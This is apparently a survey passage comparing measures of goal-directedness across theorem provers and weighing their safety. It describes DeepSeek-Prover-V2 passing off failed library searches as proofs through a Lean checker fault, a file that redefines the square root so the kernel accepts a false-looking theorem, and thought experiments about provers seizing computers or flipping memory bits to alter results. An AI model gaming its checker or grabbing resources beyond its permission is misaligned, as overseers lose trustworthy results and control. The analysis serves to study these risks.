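No single check is enough. While investigating the case, Zhu found a separate fault in Lean 4.19.0. The fault made `#print axioms` report that an incomplete proof of `False` depended on no axioms, although Lean displayed an error elsewhere. Rute recommended combining several checks.

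A prover that can write definitions as well as proofs might also change the meaning of the theorem. To show this, David Xu wrote a file that redefines the square root symbol so that √*x* means *x*, and then proves that 2 = √2. The kernel accepts the proof because the statement it receives is 2 = 2. SafeVerify rejects the file because the recorded theorem differs from the required one. Xu also noted that Lean code can run commands on the computer, so in principle a prover could tamper with the checking program.

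Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a newer tool, comparator, which restricts the axioms a proof can use and bans some risky tactics, including `native_decide`, which settles a claim by running compiled code. A proof that uses `native_decide` relies on Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of `False`. A fault in the kernel itself could get past any tool that reruns the same kernel, so catching it would require one of Lean's independently written kernels.

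These checks are most useful during training. If developers apply them only to the final results, they can remove false proofs from the score, but the model has already learned to write such proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks to decide the reward.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker accepts a correct proof of a badly translated problem. Examples include the two PutnamBench statements that Tsoukalas corrected and Erdős Problem 124, which Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the mistranslation of Problem 124 until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

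Some mistranslations come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, because there are no negative natural numbers. A translator might write (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*, which looks true but fails for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, where the left side is 3. Other translations omit a condition or part of the question. An earlier version of one problem in the benchmark CombiBench had contradictory hypotheses, so any conclusion followed from them. The revised DeepSeek paper also includes a case in which the model used inconsistent hypotheses in a CombiBench problem.

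Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a program to check 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The program raised 4,833 warnings and certified a defect, such as a counterexample or an unsound axiom, for 398 of them. Half of the 398 were axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. If a problem file assumes a claim as an axiom, a prover can cite that axiom instead of proving anything. These totals do not give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and many of the warnings may be false alarms.

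Mistranslation can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. The 7B DeepSeek model then solved three of them and a Kimina model solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. In their tests on another benchmark, ProofNet, provers scored lower on a corrected version because some of the original statements had been too weak.

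A mistranslation reveals less about a prover's goal than a faulty checker does. Aristotle proved the statement it was given, whereas the false DeepSeek proofs proved nothing. A prover that receives only the formal statement cannot detect that the mathematician meant something else. Testing whether a prover aims to answer the intended question would require giving it the original wording too and seeing whether it reports the difference.

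### What each criterion would have predicted

The toy problem shows how much the scores depend on which goal the observer has in mind. Suppose a fault makes the checker accept six sequences that are not proofs, as well as the two that are. If the first of the six in alphabetical order is *acbda*, the searching prover returns it. The lookup prover still returns *bdaac*, which is a proof.

| Prover | Output | MEG for "accepted" (bits) | MEG for "genuine proof" (bits) |
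|---|---|---:|---:|
| Searching prover | *acbda*, not a proof | 7 | 0.003 |
| Lookup prover | *bdaac*, a proof | 7 | 9 |

Optimization power gives the same figures, except that the searching prover scores exactly 0 for the goal of a genuine proof. Before the fault appeared, both provers scored 9 bits for either goal. The searching prover goes wrong because it responds to its checker, and the lookup prover stays right only because its output does not depend on the checker.

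These measures can describe the DeepSeek case once somebody has audited the proofs, but they could not have predicted it. If an observer had recorded only outputs that a working checker accepted, the two goals would have explained those outputs equally well. To tell the goals apart in advance, the observer would have had to test the model with a deliberately faulty checker, retraining it if necessary.

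Under the intentional stance, neither a goal of finding genuine proofs nor a goal of having proofs accepted predicts the 7B model's behavior well. If the model wanted genuine proofs, it would not present a failed library search as a finished argument. If it wanted acceptance and knew about the fault, it would use the trick on every problem it could not otherwise solve, and it would not have failed on 635 PutnamBench problems. A more accurate description is that the model tends to repeat patterns that training rewarded. A coherence test would not have revealed the problem, because preferring accepted outputs to rejected ones is consistent.

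The causal definition does better. It counts the training process as the agent, and that process adapts the policy to the checker's actual acceptance rule, rather than the one the developers intended. A fault can therefore shape the policy, although the definition does not predict whether the model will find one. The definition also implies that the finished model will not adapt when somebody repairs the checker. This fits Vamshi and Yang's results. In a newer version of Lean, the model occasionally tried the same trick on school competition and physics problems, but the trick never worked.

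A tool-using agent could behave differently because it reads Lean's output as it works. It might discover during a single run that a failed `apply?` produces no error. An experimenter could then tell the agent about the fault and ask for genuine proofs only. If the agent understood the instruction but kept exploiting the fault, that would be evidence that it was pursuing acceptance by the checker.

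The saturation prover E cannot exploit a faulty checker, because it receives no outside verdict on its proofs. It can output a false proof only if its own code is unsound. But if a script tuned E's settings to maximize the number of proofs E reports, the script would tend to select any setting that triggered an unsound rule, unless a separate program checked the proofs.

E has no protection against a mistranslated problem. If the axioms contradict each other, it can "prove" any conjecture. It does this with fixed settings and no training, so a prover can exploit a badly stated problem without being an agent under the causal definition.

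## Where the criteria agree and where they disagree

No prover gets the same verdict from every test, and most verdicts are conditional. In the table, optimization power and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) are scores in bits, while the other tests give results closer to a yes or no. The last column is Flint's test of whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance.

| Prover | Intentional stance | Optimization power | Causal definition | MEG | Coherence | Disturbance test |
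|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup prover | Agent, judged by one answer | 9 bits; almost 0 if the proofs vary | No, unless the system includes whoever fills the table | 9 bits; almost 0 if the checker changes | Fails if somebody renames the rules | No, if the change is to its stored proof |
| Searching prover | Agent by its answers, device by its submissions | 9 bits against one random guess; 0.54 against 451 | Yes if only the final proof is a variable; no if each submission is | 9 bits for answers; under 4% of the maximum for submissions | Passes, if any accepted proof will do | Yes, unless the change skips both proofs |
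| Saturation prover (E) | Agent on easy theorems, device in its choice of clauses | High for a hard proof; depends on how steps are counted | No, unless the system includes an automatic tuner | 0 for clauses in the small example; unknown on hard problems | Fails for clauses, unless the turn number is part of the option | Yes, for some deleted clauses |
| Trained search prover (AlphaProof) | Agent, if the only rival is its list of weights | High for a hard proof; lower if the library holds a key lemma | Yes for training; depends on the graph for one search | Unknown without a fixed list of tactics | Untested; training penalized long proofs | Probably, if the change is to an estimate in its tree |
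| Whole-proof language model (DeepSeek-Prover-V2) | Agent against its exact weights; uncertain against a smaller model | High against random text; modest against its own single attempts | Generally no when frozen; yes in training | Probably high for "accepted", if random text almost never passes | Untested; attempts vary by chance | No for a faulty line of code; perhaps for a mistake in its reasoning |
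| Tool-using prover agent (Numina-Lean-Agent) | Agent, if its goal includes helping to formalize the paper | High over proofs; undefined over files and money | Depends on whether Lean's replies count as experience or observations | Unknown without a model of how its tools respond | Untested; needs the same subtask alone and in a larger task | Probably, if Lean reports the error |

The scores for the toy provers are exact because the problem is small enough to calculate. Most entries for real provers are predictions based on how the systems work, since nobody seems to have published the experiments. For example, AlphaProof should recover from a wrong estimate in its search tree, because later visits to that branch would bring new information from Lean.

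### Three disagreements

The lookup prover and the searching prover both return *bdaac*, so any test that uses only that answer treats them alike. But after most changes to its memory, or a change in what the checker accepts, the searching prover still finds a proof and the lookup prover doesn't. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint draws a similar distinction between Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how improbable the final state is, and his own, which depends on whether the system would still reach that state after a disturbance.

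Once the checker changes, MEG also separates the two provers, using only their answers. The disagreement therefore depends on how many situations the observer looks at, not simply on whether a test examines output or mechanism.

The criteria disagree in a different way about DeepSeek-Prover-V2. At the end of training, the model has the same weights as the frozen copy that people download. Both write any given proof with the same probability, so every measure of output must give them the same score. But the causal verdict changes when training stops, because nothing then adjusts the weights if Lean's rules change. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, not a defect, because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

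With E, the verdict depends on whether an observer records clauses or whole theorems. E alternates between two rules for choosing clauses, so it appears to keep reversing its preferences, and no single ranking of clauses fits its choices. Its results on whole theorems are much steadier. Schulz's totals imply that when he named expressions at every level, E still solved at least 95% of the problems it had solved in their original wording.

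### Three decisions behind the verdicts

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers a general explanation for such disagreements. It starts from a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its behavior in light of them. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment by the observer, and the four commitments together form a *reference frame*. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has a goal if the observer counts "set the room to 20°C" as one.

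Most disagreements about provers come from three decisions: where the system ends, what counts as an outcome, and how long the system has to adapt. Each can reverse a verdict on DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Whether a theorem prover passes Flint's test can depend on what counts as part of the system. The model alone fails if somebody inserts a faulty line while it is writing a proof. In practice, a small program usually samples many attempts from the model and keeps any that Lean accepts. If that program is part of the system, the system passes, because Lean rejects the spoiled attempt and another can still succeed. Flint thought it was often a mistake to look for the one part that does the optimizing, and compared it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

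The number of agents can also depend on how the observer divides the system. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a learning system has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward each action will earn. The actor aims to follow the critic's advice, and the critic aims to predict accurately. A detailed causal graph contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser graph of the same system contains one agent that pursues the reward. A modeler who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The same question of how many agents to count applies to Numina-Lean-Agent's informal prover, which has a writer and a critic.

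**What counts as an outcome.** Vamshi and Yang found that some outputs of the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed at first but were not genuine proofs. The model hit a very small target in those cases if the outcome is "accepted", but missed if the outcome is "a genuine proof". The conflict between E's clauses and its theorems also comes from the choice of outcome. The level of detail matters too. MacDermott and colleagues note that a variable with two possible values may give a different MEG score from one with many.

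**How long the system has to adapt.** The time allowed for adaptation can change a verdict even if the boundary stays fixed. If the system is the model together with its training program, a ban on `linarith` probably won't change the next proof but should change proofs written many rounds later. Kenton and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if it comes before the agent settles on a policy, and *post-policy* if it comes too late for the agent to adapt. The ban is post-policy for the next proof and pre-policy for the later ones.

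*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A frozen prover, for example, adapts to the theorem but not to the checker.

The paper calls the observer's commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong. An observer has a good reason to leave training out of the system when planning to run the frozen model for a week, and to include it when designing the training reward. The argument is also purely philosophical so far, with no formal definition of a frame.

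*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with genuine agency only in the highest. But something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A seated passenger's speed can be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometers an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are facts. The harder problem is that nobody has a rule for converting a verdict on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 alone into a verdict on the model together with its training process, as physicists have for converting one speed into the other.

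### Rajcic and Søgaard's critique

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize *behavioral* approaches, which infer goals from what a system does, and *mechanistic* approaches, which look for goals inside it. Their main examples are MacDermott and colleagues' MEG, which is behavioral, and Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which are mechanistic.

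One problem for behavioral approaches is that goals are vague. It is unclear whether a mouse that wants cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to some. A mathematician who wants a proof might reject one that runs to a million lines and explains nothing. Another problem is that a goal may be out of reach. If a maze contains no cheese, no action serves the mouse's goal better than another. The same is true when a prover works on an unprovable statement, though its behavior on other statements would usually still be informative.

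Rajcic and Søgaard develop the problem of other agents in the most detail. They imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and respond to each other's decisions. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Models that include this kind of reasoning quickly become too large to compute, but leaving it out may make them predict badly.

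Provers mostly avoid this problem, because Lean applies fixed rules and doesn't try to anticipate what a prover will submit. But over months or years, Lean's developers repair faults that provers have exploited, so a model covering that period would have to include the developers too.

Mechanistic approaches have a different difficulty because very different internal states can produce the same behavior. One prover could track its search by counting its submissions, and another by crossing sequences off a list. Both would pursue a proof equally well, but a classifier trained on the memory of one might not recognize the other.

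Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. For the searching prover, the information about which sequences count as proofs is entirely in the checker. This makes the prover hard to classify using the experiments proposed in *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, which are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about their goals.

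To show how hard it is to find goals in a network, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained two kinds of classifier to identify the task from a network's weights alone, and neither did better than chance. The result is a useful warning about reading goals from weights, but another kind of classifier might have succeeded. It is also weak evidence about what can be read from a network's activity while it works. Arghal and colleagues recovered much of a language model's apparent map of a grid from its activity, along with some of its planned moves. The activity contained more information about the model's surroundings and longer plans before it reasoned in words, and more about its next move afterwards.

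A system may not need to represent its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains kept track of progress through a task without necessarily representing the goal. AlphaProof's network does something a little like this when it estimates how many steps remain in a proof. The estimate can guide work on any theorem, so a researcher looking inside the network for a goal specific to one theorem might find only a general measure of progress.

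### What a stated model can still establish

The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is to accept that a score describes only the fit between a formal model and a system, but to add that a verdict relative to a stated model can still be wrong and can still be compared with other verdicts under the same model. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures in suitable settings.

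Kenton and colleagues give an example of how stating the model can turn a disagreement into a question of fact. An earlier proposal aimed to make content recommenders safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. A causal graph of this design seemed to show that the recommender had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such a user model from past clicks, so people's reactions to recommendations affect the user model and, through it, what the recommender learns to show them. Whether the original conclusion holds depends on how the engineers built the user model, which they can check.

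Arghal and colleagues' method shows how such a verdict can fail. They state the goal and compute the best route before they examine the model's moves. A model whose only goal is to reach the goal square should fetch a key when a locked door blocks the way and ignore the key when there is no door. The model fetched the key in every run with a door, but it sometimes fetched the key when there was no door, so the prediction was partly wrong. The causal definition's prediction about DeepSeek's frozen 7B model was more accurate, since the model still occasionally tried to exploit a fault in Lean after Lean's developers had repaired it.

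The reply has limits because MEG tends to be higher in larger decision problems, which offer more opportunities to show evidence of a goal. A score of 1,000 bits for a prover that writes text therefore doesn't make it a hundred times as goal-directed as the searching prover. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions differ, because those actions can lead to different situations. The reply also doesn't determine which model to use. Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead simulating many interacting agents and observing what they do, but researchers would still have to choose the environment and which behavior to record. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that simulations based on how people use AI today may not match later use.

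### Where the tests agree

The random guesser, which isn't in the table, fails every test. It has almost no optimization power, its choices fit no stable ordering, and it doesn't respond to its checker. This agreement between the tests isn't very informative, since a system that chooses at random should fail any reasonable test.

The criteria agree about the other toy provers partly because they share assumptions. For a prover that always succeeds, optimization power and MEG for finding a proof both equal −log<sub>2</sub>(*c*), where *c* is the chance that a random sequence is a proof. In the toy problem, the intentional-stance comparison also gives this number if its only rival hypothesis is the know-nothing device. All three results come from comparing success with a uniform guess, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

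The causal definition and the disturbance test overlap less, because the first involves changing what the system's actions do and the second involves changing its current state or surroundings. They give different verdicts on E, which can recover when some clauses are deleted but doesn't adapt when the checker bans one of its inference rules. Agreement between them is therefore more informative. The searching prover passes both, at least in the simple causal graph, and the lookup prover fails both. AlphaProof and Numina-Lean-Agent would probably pass both if their causal graphs treat Lean's replies as experience. So would DeepSeek-Prover-V2 during training, when further rounds could repair moderate damage to its weights.

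In each of these systems, the checker's verdict on one attempt affects what the system does next. The searching prover implements this feedback in a few lines of code, so passing both tests doesn't require much sophistication. An engineer can find the feedback by reading about how the provers work, without any theory of agency. The two tests would be more useful for a system whose design only its developer knows, because experimenters could detect the feedback by changing the checker and watching what the system does.

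## Whether the verdicts match the danger

The searching prover meets the causal definition and passes the disturbance test, but it is harmless because it can only submit five-letter sequences to a checker. A verdict of "agent" is therefore weak evidence of danger. People who study AI risk disagree about whether far more capable provers would be safe to run, including one that could settle the great open problems of mathematics.

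### The case that provers are safe

A system could carry out a request to cure cancer in many ways, some of them terrible. A request to prove a theorem leaves much less open, because the formal statement fixes what counts as success, and success depends only on symbols. A prover can find a valid proof without knowing anything about people, money or computers, and the proof doesn't move the world toward any particular outcome.

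Some people have hoped to make other AI systems safe by stating the problem of building a safe AI as a theorem and asking an automated theorem prover for a proof. The usual objection is that nobody knows how to write the theorem. For example, someone could ask for a program that picks the best action when given a correct description of what each action leads to and how good that result is. Such a program is trivial, because it only has to find the best result in the description. Producing the description is hard, because it takes a usable model of the world and a precise account of what people value, and anyone who had both would already have done most of the work. This is an objection to the plan's usefulness, and it gives almost no reason to doubt that the prover is safe.

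The *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the standard axioms of set theory, is a thought experiment that restricts a prover as far as possible. People choose a statement in advance, and a powerful AI in a sealed environment sends a proof to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys the verifier so that nobody ever reads the proof. If the verifier works correctly, the AI cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can still withhold a proof and let people conclude that the statement is too hard to prove or has no proof.

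The one-bit limit applies to each question, so a user can extract more by asking many questions. In the toy problem, a user could ask whether there is a proof among the first 512 sequences in alphabetical order, then among the first 256, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions can identify *bdaac*, as long as the oracle never withholds an answer. A proof with millions of lines would probably take billions of questions.

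The main objection to the oracle is that it would not be much use, because researchers rarely know exactly which statement they need proved, and finding the right one is often most of the work. If the AI could also suggest statements, it would have many more ways to influence people, and the design would lose much of its safety.

### A machine that needs more computers

Minsky's thought experiment, in which a machine takes over the earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, combines a harmless goal with much more freedom to act. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit him with the idea in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In a version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine turns the whole solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. It does this without hostility, because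 more hardware improves its chance of success and its goal gives it no reason to leave any unused.

In a variant of the toy problem, the prover can make 100 submissions on its own computer and 100 more on each computer it takes over, and the two proofs could be anywhere in the list. The prover has a 19% chance of finding a proof with 100 different submissions, 35% with 200 and 50% with 300. It needs 1,023 to be certain of success. A system that ranked its plans by this chance alone would take over ten other computers, the last of them to raise its chance from 99.95% to 100%. For an open problem, nobody can say in advance how much computing would be enough, so more would always look useful.

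A small change to the goal can make a large difference. If the system scores 1 for a proof and loses 0.16 for each extra computer, it takes over one computer and stops. The first computer raises its chance of finding a proof by about 17 percentage points, which outweighs the penalty, but the second would add only 15.

The searching prover can't take over a computer, because all it can do is submit sequences. E can't either. Numina-Lean-Agent is closer to the machine in the thought experiment, since it runs code and spends money on computing. But to take over other computers, it would also have to know how to obtain them and expect them to help. Even then, it might have learned not to take them without permission.

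### Danger in the search itself

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online post based on a conversation with Wentworth, attributes the danger to the difficulty of a search rather than to the system that carries it out. Most possible plans for curing cancer, for example, would achieve nothing. Most of those that would work involve acquiring money, equipment and influence, because large projects need them. Human values are complicated, so most ways of acquiring influence conflict with them, and a plan that doesn't is unlikely to be found unless someone specifically searches for it.

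On this view, an oracle that only prints plans has the same problem as a robot that carries them out. People could read each plan before using it, but they might not recognize a harmful one. They might also have to reject a huge number of plans before finding one that was both effective and safe.

One reader responded by substituting other tasks for "cure cancer", including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time but clearly fails for chess, so it doesn't explain where the danger begins. Another reader suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the world. Chess is easy and isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is neither. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so this reader thought a safe system could probably solve it.

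This seems right as long as the search covers only proofs. A list of all Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis would include many that are long and baffling, but none that acquires any resources. A search over actions is different. Many sequences of actions end with an accepted proof on a disk, and some of them begin by taking over other people's computers. (In Demski's terms, the first search is selection and the second is control.)

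Other readers argued that a sufficiently general system would behave dangerously even at chess. Most people who had to win a game would get hold of a strong chess program rather than study chess for years. A very powerful optimizer whose only goal was to beat a grandmaster might gather computers, stop anyone from switching it off, or drug its opponent. The reader who had proposed the other tasks agreed that such a system would be dangerous, but was asking how agentic the *first* system to manage a task has to be. Evolution adapted people more to building civilizations than to doing mathematics, so a machine might overtake them at mathematics while still being much worse than them at taking over the world.

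But original research may be hard to separate from the general pursuit of outcomes. A mathematician working on an open problem sets intermediate targets, notices when an approach has stalled, and looks for whatever is missing. A system that did this reliably would have to judge its steps by whether they brought it closer to the result. It might then treat a time limit or a missing password as another obstacle to the proof.

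The history of provers gives some evidence against this argument. In 1996, William McCune's EQP, a hand-built prover broadly similar to E, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP derived equations according to fixed rules, so a system can produce at least some original mathematics without flexibly pursuing outcomes. However, many of the recent results come from systems that do revise their approach, including the basic agent that solved nine Erdős problems. It isn't clear whether harder problems require such behavior or whether it is just the most efficient way to solve them with current language models.

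### Whether a game program could exploit its own computer

A related dispute is whether a powerful enough program that plays games by searching a tree of moves would come to win by altering the stored result of the game. A chess program of this kind considers only legal moves, which its programmers can describe completely. But it also runs on a physical computer, where reading one row of a memory chip many times in quick succession can flip bits in a neighboring row, an effect called Rowhammer. In principle, the program could compute in a pattern that flipped the bits recording the result.

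Searching deeper would only make the program better at chess, because it compares moves by looking ahead under the rules of chess, which do not mention memory chips. This may change if the program learns from recorded results. If some pattern of computation happened to turn a recorded loss into a win, training would reinforce the pattern, even if the program had no concept of memory. The policy would then have adapted to the hardware as well as to the rules, which is the kind of dependence the causal definition is meant to detect.

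The same distinction applies to provers. With fixed settings, E gets no feedback that could reward such a trick. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from the verdicts of a real Lean program, and the smaller DeepSeek model came to exploit a bug in that program. Exploiting the hardware by chance would be far harder than writing `apply?` once, and nobody seems to have reported a prover doing it. A tool-using agent built on a language model would not have to rely on chance, because such models learn from text that includes descriptions of known attacks, so its general knowledge could matter more than the depth of its search.

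### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It describes where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

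A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had reviewed it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the complete proof in under half an hour.

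The verification was partly like the provability oracle, because the checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute commands, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. But dozens of people also compiled the original files, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product. Mathematicians will also want much more than a verdict. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

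Alpöge directed much of the work. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

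Nothing in these accounts resembles Minsky's scenario. An earlier attempt, in which Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, does not resemble it either. Claude found a more limited result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

Still, one successful project shows very little about safety. If one in twenty such projects led to a serious unauthorized action, a single project would have a 95% chance of passing without one. It would take 59 independent projects without an incident to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The Lean files also record only the finished argument, not what Claude did while looking for it. Claude was working for a company with a great deal of computing power, whereas the thought experiment concerns a machine that is short of resources and able to take more, so a failing project would be a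 better test.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a general-purpose model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture but took unwanted actions during other tasks. The company then paused internal access to the model and later restored limited access under monitoring. Good behavior on a mathematics problem is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave elsewhere.

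### A specialized prover that regained tool use

A model that can only write proofs might seem safer than a general-purpose agent. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how durable this specialization is. They studied a version of Goedel-Prover-V2 that its developers had made by training Qwen3-32B, a general language model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on a benchmark of calls to outside software, while the prover scored close to zero and rarely used tools even when instructed to.

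Chung and colleagues first tried blending the weights of Qwen3-32B and Goedel-Prover-V2. Giving more weight to Qwen3-32B restored tool use but made the blend worse at proving theorems. They then used the two models together to create new training examples. Qwen3-32B searched Lean's library for relevant theorems, and Goedel-Prover-V2 used the results to write the proof. This way, 21% of the proofs compiled, compared with under 1% when Qwen3-32B wrote them itself. They kept only the examples in which the proof compiled and used at least one theorem from the search.

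Training on 100 of these examples raised the prover's score for calling outside software to 83.8%. All 100 were about searching Lean's library, and none involved the general-purpose software in the benchmark. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level problems, the share of theorems the prover solved within 32 attempts rose from 21.5% to 25.8%. On the easier miniF2F, it fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

The specialized training had suppressed the ability without removing it, so a low score for tool use doesn't show that a prover will remain unable to use tools. Anyone with the model's weights and suitable hardware could repeat the retraining. But people had to choose the examples and run the training, so the prover didn't regain the ability by itself. And the benchmark measures whether a model calls software correctly, which is only one of the abilities a dangerous agent would need.

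### Harm through a proof's content

A prover that takes no actions in the world could still produce a harmful result. Encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A proof that some method solves one of these problems quickly could help an attacker, and a fully formal proof would often contain the method.

In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had found a way to break widely used encryption. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic then published papers with results produced by unreleased Claude models on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for exchanging encryption keys and signing data. *Anthropics AI finds weak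 spot in future encryption* (Anews, 2026) adds that Anthropic also released machine-checked proofs.

The algorithm poses no practical threat at present, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that using the algorithm to break either standard would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

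The advance is that, for a fixed number of structured components, the computation needed for the attack grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of each component. As a simplified example, if *n* doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> (with base-2 logarithms) grows by a factor of about two million, whereas 2<sup>*n*</sup> grows by a factor of 2<sup>1024</sup>. Making the components larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding components, so the advance doesn't directly apply to them. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems.

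Another result came closer to practical use. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, after 60 hours of work. Experts had already reviewed HAWK in two rounds over two years. The new attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, so attacking a key with 128 bits of strength, for example, would take 2<sup>64</sup> times less computation. The discovery came at a useful time because HAWK was still only a candidate for standardization.

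The harm from such a result would depend on what it reveals and who has it, not on whether the system that found it was an agent. Suppose the toy checker is a combination lock. The searching prover and the lookup prover both return *bdaac*, which opens the lock, so a thief could use the output of either one.

Restricting a prover's actions therefore doesn't prevent this kind of harm. The provability oracle offers more protection because nobody sees the proof, but attackers could still learn from a single bit that a fast method exists and is worth looking for. For published results, much of the protection comes from careful disclosure. Anthropic shared its lattice results with cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publishing them. CIRG recommends building systems that can replace a broken encryption method quickly, and combining methods that rely on different kinds of mathematics.

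### Comparing the criteria with the sources of danger

Four features of a prover affect how dangerous it could be: its access to the world, its general knowledge, its persistence when it meets an obstacle, and the harm people could do with its results. The ratings below are rough judgments based on how the developers built and ran each prover.

| Prover | Access to the world | General knowledge | Persistence | Harmful use of results |
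|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation prover (E) | Very low | None | Low | Low |
| Whole-proof language model (DeepSeek-Prover-V2) | Very low | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Trained search prover (AlphaProof) | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Tool-using prover agent (Numina-Lean-Agent) | High | High | High | High |

Numina-Lean-Agent has or ties for the highest rating in every column. The order of the others depends on the column. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can discuss mathematics in ordinary language but writes each proof in a single attempt. AlphaProof works only on formal mathematics but can spend days retraining itself on one problem. The last column reflects the difficulty of the theorems each system can prove, since an easy theorem is unlikely to give an attacker anything new.

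**Optimization power** can't rank provers that prove the same theorem. Comparing the hardest theorems each system can prove will probably give a ranking close to the one in the last column. But the score is the same for a proof that breaks a cipher and an equally rare proof about a board game.

The intentional stance's verdicts come closest to matching which systems have general knowledge, since it tends to favor treating the three neural provers, but not E, as agents. But a system can be hard to understand even if it knows little about the world. AlphaGo's network deals only with Go, yet it would also look like an agent by Orseau and colleagues' reasoning.

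The causal definition and the disturbance test match persistence fairly well. AlphaProof and Numina-Lean-Agent, the two most persistent provers, are also the most likely to satisfy both. But E with a script that tunes its settings also satisfies the causal definition, though it is no more dangerous than E alone. The tests would reveal more about danger if experimenters chose the disturbance with danger in mind. For example, they could give Numina-Lean-Agent a budget too small for a theorem and see whether it stops, asks for more money, or looks for a way around the limit.

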